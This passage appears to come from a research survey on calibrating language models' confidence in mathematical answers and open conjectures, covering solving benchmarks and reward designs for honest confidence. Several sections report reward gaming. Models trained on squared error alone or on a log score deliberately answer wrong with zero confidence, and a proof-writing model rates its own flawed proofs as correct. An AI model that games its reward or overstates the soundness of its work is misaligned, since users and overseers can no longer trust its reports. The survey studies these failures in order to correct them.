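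Khaitan and colleagues met the same problem in two of their own statements. One conjecture said that, under certain conditions, only quadratic functions *f* of two variables satisfy the equation

$$\sum_{i,j} f^{ij}\,w_{ij} = 0, \qquad w = (\det D^2 f)^a,$$

where *D*²*f* is the matrix of second derivatives of *f*, *f<sup>ij</sup>* are the entries of its inverse, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* are the second derivatives of *w*. Their version allowed *a* = 0. In that case *w* is 1 everywhere, its derivatives vanish, and the equation holds for every suitable *f*. The model offered *f* = ½(*x*² + *y*²) + *x*⁴, which is not quadratic. The researchers counted this as a failure, because it did not address the problem for nonzero *a*.

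A model can reasonably be 99% sure that a conjecture is false as written and 80% sure that the intended version is true. A question about "the conjecture" could refer to either version. This ambiguity is especially difficult with recent preprints, because their conjectures often depend on assumptions stated elsewhere or left out.

### What a larger budget buys

The chance of solving a conjecture depends on how much is spent on it. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) measured this with 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model had to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. With up to $50 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 147 (30%). With up to $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random subset of 100.

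The larger budget explains only part of this difference, since Claude Fable 5 attempted just the subset. Adamczewski estimates that the success rate rises by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, which implies about six points for a fourfold increase. Some of the Lean statements may also misstate the original conjectures, and such errors tend to make a problem easier.

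Success rates are much lower on famous problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures selected for difficulty and interest. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

| Conjectures | Who chose them | Budget for each | Best result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
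| 87 in geometric analysis | The model itself | Not specified | 9 solved (10%) | Model review and Lean |
| 200 from recent preprints | Random draw | Up to three passes | 125 proposed solutions (62%) | Model review only |
| 492 on integer sequences | A model, from a larger collection | $50 | 147 solved (30%) | Lean |
| 100 of those 492 | Random draw | $200 | 44 solved (44%) | Lean |
| 68 of Erdős's problems | A specialist | $300 | 2 solved (3%) | Lean |

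In further attempts on the Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra refuted one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four. It refuted a third in two of four attempts, and proved two more in one of three attempts each. Adamczewski and Bloom varied the budget and the setup between attempts, so these rates are not clean estimates of the probability of success, but a forecast near 1 would have been right for the first two conjectures and too high for the others. One refutation cost $405, so it counted as a failure in the $300 test even though the conjecture was false.

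This makes the forecasts in geometric analysis harder to interpret. Khaitan and colleagues asked for problems that the model could solve in one or two focused sessions, but the work lasted almost three weeks, and the original list was drawn up with several weeks of work in mind. It is unclear which of these time frames the forecasts were for. If they were for one or two sessions, the model was even more overconfident than the figures suggest.

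None of these benchmarks measures credence. A model that solved 30% of a set of conjectures would get the same score on OEIS Open or FrontierMath Erdős whether its credences in the other 70% were excellent or terrible.

### Credences that nobody has scored

No published study appears to have asked language models, before and after reasoning, for the probability that an open conjecture is true, and later scored the answers. Such a study would allow the most direct comparison with a logical inductor. The nearest thing is a poll, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, in which six models voted on whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. One chose "true" as the best bet, citing computations, analogies and expert opinion. The votes don't show whether a model's credence was 0.6 or 0.99, and they can't yet be scored because the hypothesis is unresolved.

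A model may repeat how confident mathematicians sound in its training data. This is a sensible way to form a first credence, but it does not depend on reasoning, and it can fail. Mathematicians widely believed the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, until a language model constructed a counterexample (Boldt, 2026, *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*). One such failure does not show that the experts were overconfident, but it does mean that researchers need to record a model's credence before it reasons, to separate what it has read from what it has worked out.

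Suitable problems are now available in *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which contains 110 problems settled in 2026 and 90 still open, each with a Lean statement. A researcher could ask an older model, without web access, for its credence in the statements settled after its training ended, let it reason, and ask again. Yao and colleagues tested only whether models could solve the problems. Without access to outside sources, seven systems each solved between zero and seven of 40 settled problems, so a model would often have to state a credence without having a proof. For 55 of the 110 settled problems, an AI system did the main mathematical work, according to the published solution, so the researcher would have to exclude models related to that system.

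Settled conjectures are not a fair sample of all conjectures. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 conjectures, of which 90 are true. Counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs, so within a year mathematicians refute 8 of the 10 false conjectures and prove 12 of the 90 true ones. Only 12 of the 20 settled conjectures are true, so the model seems overconfident by 30 percentage points, although it is perfectly calibrated over all 100. Comparing the same model's Brier scores before and after reasoning would reduce this problem but not remove it, because reasoning may help most on the conjectures that are easy to settle.

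## Training models to report honest confidence

Overconfidence in reasoning models could come from the long text they write or from the reward used to train them to write it. Researchers can separate the two by changing the reward while leaving the reasoning mostly unchanged. In a logical inductor, credences act as prices in a simulated market. At a credence of 0.7, a claim costs 0.7 and pays 1 if it turns out to be true. Traders, which are programs that bet in this market, profit from inaccurate credences, and their bets push the prices toward better ones. The nearest counterpart in training is a reward that falls when the model's stated confidence is wrong.

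### A reward that ignores confidence

In the usual training, a reasoning model answers each problem several times, and a program checks the answers against a key. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct gets 0.6 on average, whether its stated confidence is 60% or 100%. Guessing always has a higher average reward than leaving the answer blank, since a blank gets 0 and even a 1% chance of being correct gives an average of 0.01.

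Such training can improve calibration on familiar problems while making confidence less informative. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B this way on mathematics. On mathematical tests, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9% and its ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26. Average confidence was already about 0.95, so it had little room to rise with accuracy. But AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.47, so the model's confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On five sets of non-mathematical questions, ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49 even though accuracy improved.

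Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B on five sets of competition problems. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, and AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. They still conclude that calibration degrades, mainly because of a measure that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. For token-probability confidence, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, while ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. They define the measure as one part of ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE unless they calculated the two differently, as they must have done.

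### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model states a confidence *q*, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². With a chance *p* of being correct, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

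The reward is greatest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, choosing the answer most likely to be correct also increases the reward. The table shows the case *p* = 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
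| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If further reasoning leads the model to an answer with a 70% chance, an honest report earns 0.49.

In practice, *p* is the share of correct answers among those the model cannot tell apart. It cannot be a physical chance, because a mathematical answer is either right or wrong as soon as the model writes it. Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain, just as a person can be uncertain about a digit of pi they have not worked out.

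Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model earns the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When the researchers trained with only the squared error, accuracy fell to zero and calibration was perfect.

The logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but it can reward a deliberate mistake more than an honest attempt. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a correct answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. At *p* = 0.6, an honest answer scores 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence scores 0. In a small game of predicting the next of five outcomes, a model trained with this score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the squared error, it made real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model trained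 with the logarithmic score didn't fall into giving invalid answers, though it did slightly worse than the one trained with the squared error.

### Results on mathematics

For their main mathematical experiment, Damani and colleagues used 15,000 problems with numerical answers from the Big-Math collection. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on correctness alone and another with the combined reward, then tested both on held-out Big-Math problems and on two older sets.

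| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | Correctness | 68.8% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Big-Math | Combined | 68.7% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 | Correctness | 59.2% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| MATH-500 | Combined | 59.8% | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | Correctness | 90.6% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| GSM8K | Combined | 89.6% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Both rewards produce nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy cannot explain the better calibration on the first two tests. On GSM8K's easy word problems, the model trained on correctness alone has the lower ECE because it is always highly confident and usually right. The other model must be underconfident on some of these problems, because overconfidence alone could not produce an ECE above 0.104 at an accuracy of 89.6%.

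The Brier scores are less impressive next to those of the earlier forecaster, which always states the model's average accuracy. The model trained with the combined reward beat this forecaster by about 0.035 on Big-Math and 0.01 on MATH-500, and did slightly worse on GSM8K. A version that first learned from 500 examples of DeepSeek-R1 analysing possible errors in solutions beat the forecaster on all three tests, by about 0.06 on the first two. A separate model trained to judge the correctness-trained model's solutions also reached an ECE of 0.10 averaged over the three tests, with an AUROC of 0.78. Those solutions evidently contained information about their correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect.

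The benefit also transferred between subjects. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on HotpotQA questions with some supporting paragraphs removed, so it often lacked the information it needed. On MATH-500, this model had an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.49 and 0.59 for the original model. Its accuracy was slightly lower (45.4% against 46.8%), so the improvement came from its confidence estimates. Transfer from mathematics to other subjects was weaker. The model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.25 on five non-mathematical datasets, about half that of its counterpart trained for correctness, but on SimpleQA it answered 12% correctly with an average confidence of about 0.66.

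### Reward or length

Damani and colleagues asked both models trained on HotpotQA to answer with and without a passage analysing their own uncertainty. This comparison gives direct evidence on whether the reward or the length of the text causes the problem. The table gives the ECE on HotpotQA and, in brackets, the average response length.

| Reward in training | Without analysis | With analysis |
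|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.37 (92 tokens) | 0.34 (224 tokens) |
| Combined | 0.09 (113 tokens) | 0.03 (249 tokens) |

Changing the reward made far more difference than adding text, though the extra text helped under both rewards. So long reasoning need not cause overconfidence, but these responses are short and concern factual questions. Even after training with the combined reward, the model might still become more confident if it builds on an algebra error for 10,000 tokens.

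### Why the reward does not always work

A model can only learn from confidence figures that it sometimes writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* examined three reasoning models before such training and found that fewer than 5% of their responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Let π<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that the model writes the *i*th possible figure, *u<sub>i</sub>* the average reward for that figure and *J* the average over all figures. The push that training gives toward the *i*th figure is

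$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

If the right confidence is 0.6 but the model writes 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.6 in the rest, training pushes it toward 0.6 about 25 times more weakly than if it wrote each figure half the time. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) but did not improve its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath, the model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

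Results from *Beyond Binary Rewards* fit this explanation. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without assistant training, from 0.53 to 0.03. It reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B only from 0.34 to 0.23.

The proposed remedy is a preparatory stage called CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence scores. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model learns to report confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks, the stage improved calibration and AUROC for five training methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

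Ma, Wen and colleagues identify a different obstacle: the two parts of the reward conflict. If a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher on correct answers, changes that make correct answers more likely also raise its confidence, while the calibration term pushes it down. This doesn't contradict the derivation above, which describes the best possible behaviour rather than how training gets there. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off.

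| Training | Accuracy, five sets | ECE, five sets | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 46.4% | 0.435 | 25.8% | 0.534 | 0.674 |
| Correctness | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 32.8% | 0.224 | 0.823 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 41.6% | 0.188 | 0.914 |

They conclude that RLCR sacrifices accuracy for calibration. Over the five sets, however, its accuracy was less than one point below that of correctness training, and it was higher on three of them. The drop on AIME 2024 was about two of the 30 problems. Unlike *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, this study found that RLCR greatly improved AUROC, so bunched confidence is not equally severe in every setup.

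### Rewards that favour certainty

Some confidence rewards do not favour honest figures even in theory. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, first teach a model to describe solution strategies without numbers, then reward it for confidence in its calculations. They find every number in a solution that does not appear in the problem and measure the entropy of the model's token probabilities at that point. The largest of these entropies, *H*<sub>max</sub>, marks the least certain calculation, and the confidence score is

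$$c = e^{-H_{\max}}.$$

A correct final answer earns an extra α*c*, and a wrong one loses β*c*. With a chance *p* of being correct, the average bonus is

$$c\,[\alpha p - \beta(1-p)].$$

This is linear in *c*, so the best value of *c* is always at one end of its range. With equal weights and *p* = 0.6, the bonus is 0.2α*c*, and the model gains most by being completely certain.

The confidence reward still raised the average accuracy of four models over six sets of word problems, by 0.9 to 2.2 points compared with rewarding correctness alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the whole method reduced the share of wrong answers with a score above 0.5 from 24.4% to 15.3%, and raised the share of right answers above that level from 20.1% to 32.1%. Scores above 0.5 had been slightly more common among wrong answers than right ones, and became about twice as common among right ones. The whole method also includes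 the change in the first stage, so the confidence reward may not account for all of this improvement. About two thirds of the right answers still scored 0.5 or less. The model solves most of these problems, so these scores are far too low to be read as probabilities of being correct.

DCPO has a similar weakness, because it penalises the absolute difference from a target like CalibSFT's. If a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones and 60% are right, equal weights give targets of 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the model minimises the average difference by always stating 0.8. The low ECE suggests that the model did not reach that point in about 120 training steps. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed rewards reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions, where a model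 loses the least reward by deliberately answering wrong with low confidence.

### A model that grades its own proofs

None of these rewards depends on whether the model's argument is sound. A model can reach a correct final answer but falsely claim to have proved it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They found that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

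They first trained the verifier on proofs that experts had graded 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. A verifier rewarded only for the right grade could invent flaws to justify it, so a second model checked whether the reported flaws were real. They then trained the proof writer to follow each proof with an analysis and a grade *s*′ of its own. If the verifier gives the proof a grade *s* and the analysis a quality score *m*, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

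$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1 - |s' - s|).$$

A flawed proof with *s* = 0 gets no reward if the model rates it as perfect, and up to 0.24 if the model reports the flaws. A valid proof gets up to 1 if the model rates it as valid. The verifier is more like a trader than a fixed formula is, because it looks for specific mistakes and keeps learning from the writer's new proofs.

However, the self-grade is not a probability. Suppose the model assigns a proof a 60% chance of being valid and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. If its analysis is good, the second part of the reward averages 0.144 for a grade of 1, 0.12 for 0.5 and 0.096 for 0. The model therefore does best to give the proof a 1, which means complete and rigorous.

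Self-grading was still useful. On 31 shortlisted IMO problems, the proofs that the model graded highest among 32 attempts were better than average, although they were judged by the verifier used to train the model. In a test with much more computation, the model generated and checked many proofs of each problem, and experts graded the best. It solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Shao and colleagues report that the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs of problems it had not fully solved, but there were only four such problems across the three competitions they tested.

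### Related claims and other budgets

Rewarding each answer separately does not make a model's confidence in related claims consistent. Suppose 70% of the claims in a training set are true, and the model cannot tell which. It gets the most reward by assigning 0.7 to every claim. If someone later asks about the negations, it may assign 0.7 to those as well, although the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. In a logical inductor, a trader could exploit this by selling both claims for a total of 1.4 and paying out only 1, since exactly one of them is true.

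Damani and colleagues tested a version of this by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. For the model with the combined reward, the sum was close to 1 on HotpotQA. It was often higher on unfamiliar questions, but still lower than the correctness-trained model's. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by training models to reason about a distribution over answers.

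Most of these rewards also apply only to the confidence at the end of a trace. A model might be well calibrated after its usual 10,000 tokens but report 0.9 confidence after 1,000, when only half of its answers are right. Finlay and colleagues train confidence both before and after reasoning. The first target is the share of attempts that succeed, and the second is whether the particular answer is correct. The second target averages to the first, so a model that learned both perfectly would satisfy the martingale property between them. On Big-Math problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best method that trains a single confidence figure. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends training to points within the trace, but it trains confidence only to be higher where the model is more likely to solve the problem,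 which would improve the ranking without making the figures accurate.

A model that is well calibrated at one reasoning budget may be poorly calibrated at another. To test whether such training helps at every budget, researchers would have to limit the trained model to different amounts of reasoning and compare its Brier scores on the same problems.

### Open conjectures have no answer key

All of these methods need a way to check the model's work. Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers because mistakes by the checking program could destabilise training. The verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* can grade a proof without a reference solution, but it gives no reward for a good credence in a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted.

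Researchers could reward the model after mathematicians settle each conjecture, but they would have few problems to train on, and settled conjectures are a biased sample. OpenFrontiers has 110 settled problems, while RLCR used 15,000. In the earlier example, only 12 of the 20 settled conjectures were true, so this reward would train a model that correctly assigned 0.9 to every conjecture to assign 0.6 instead.
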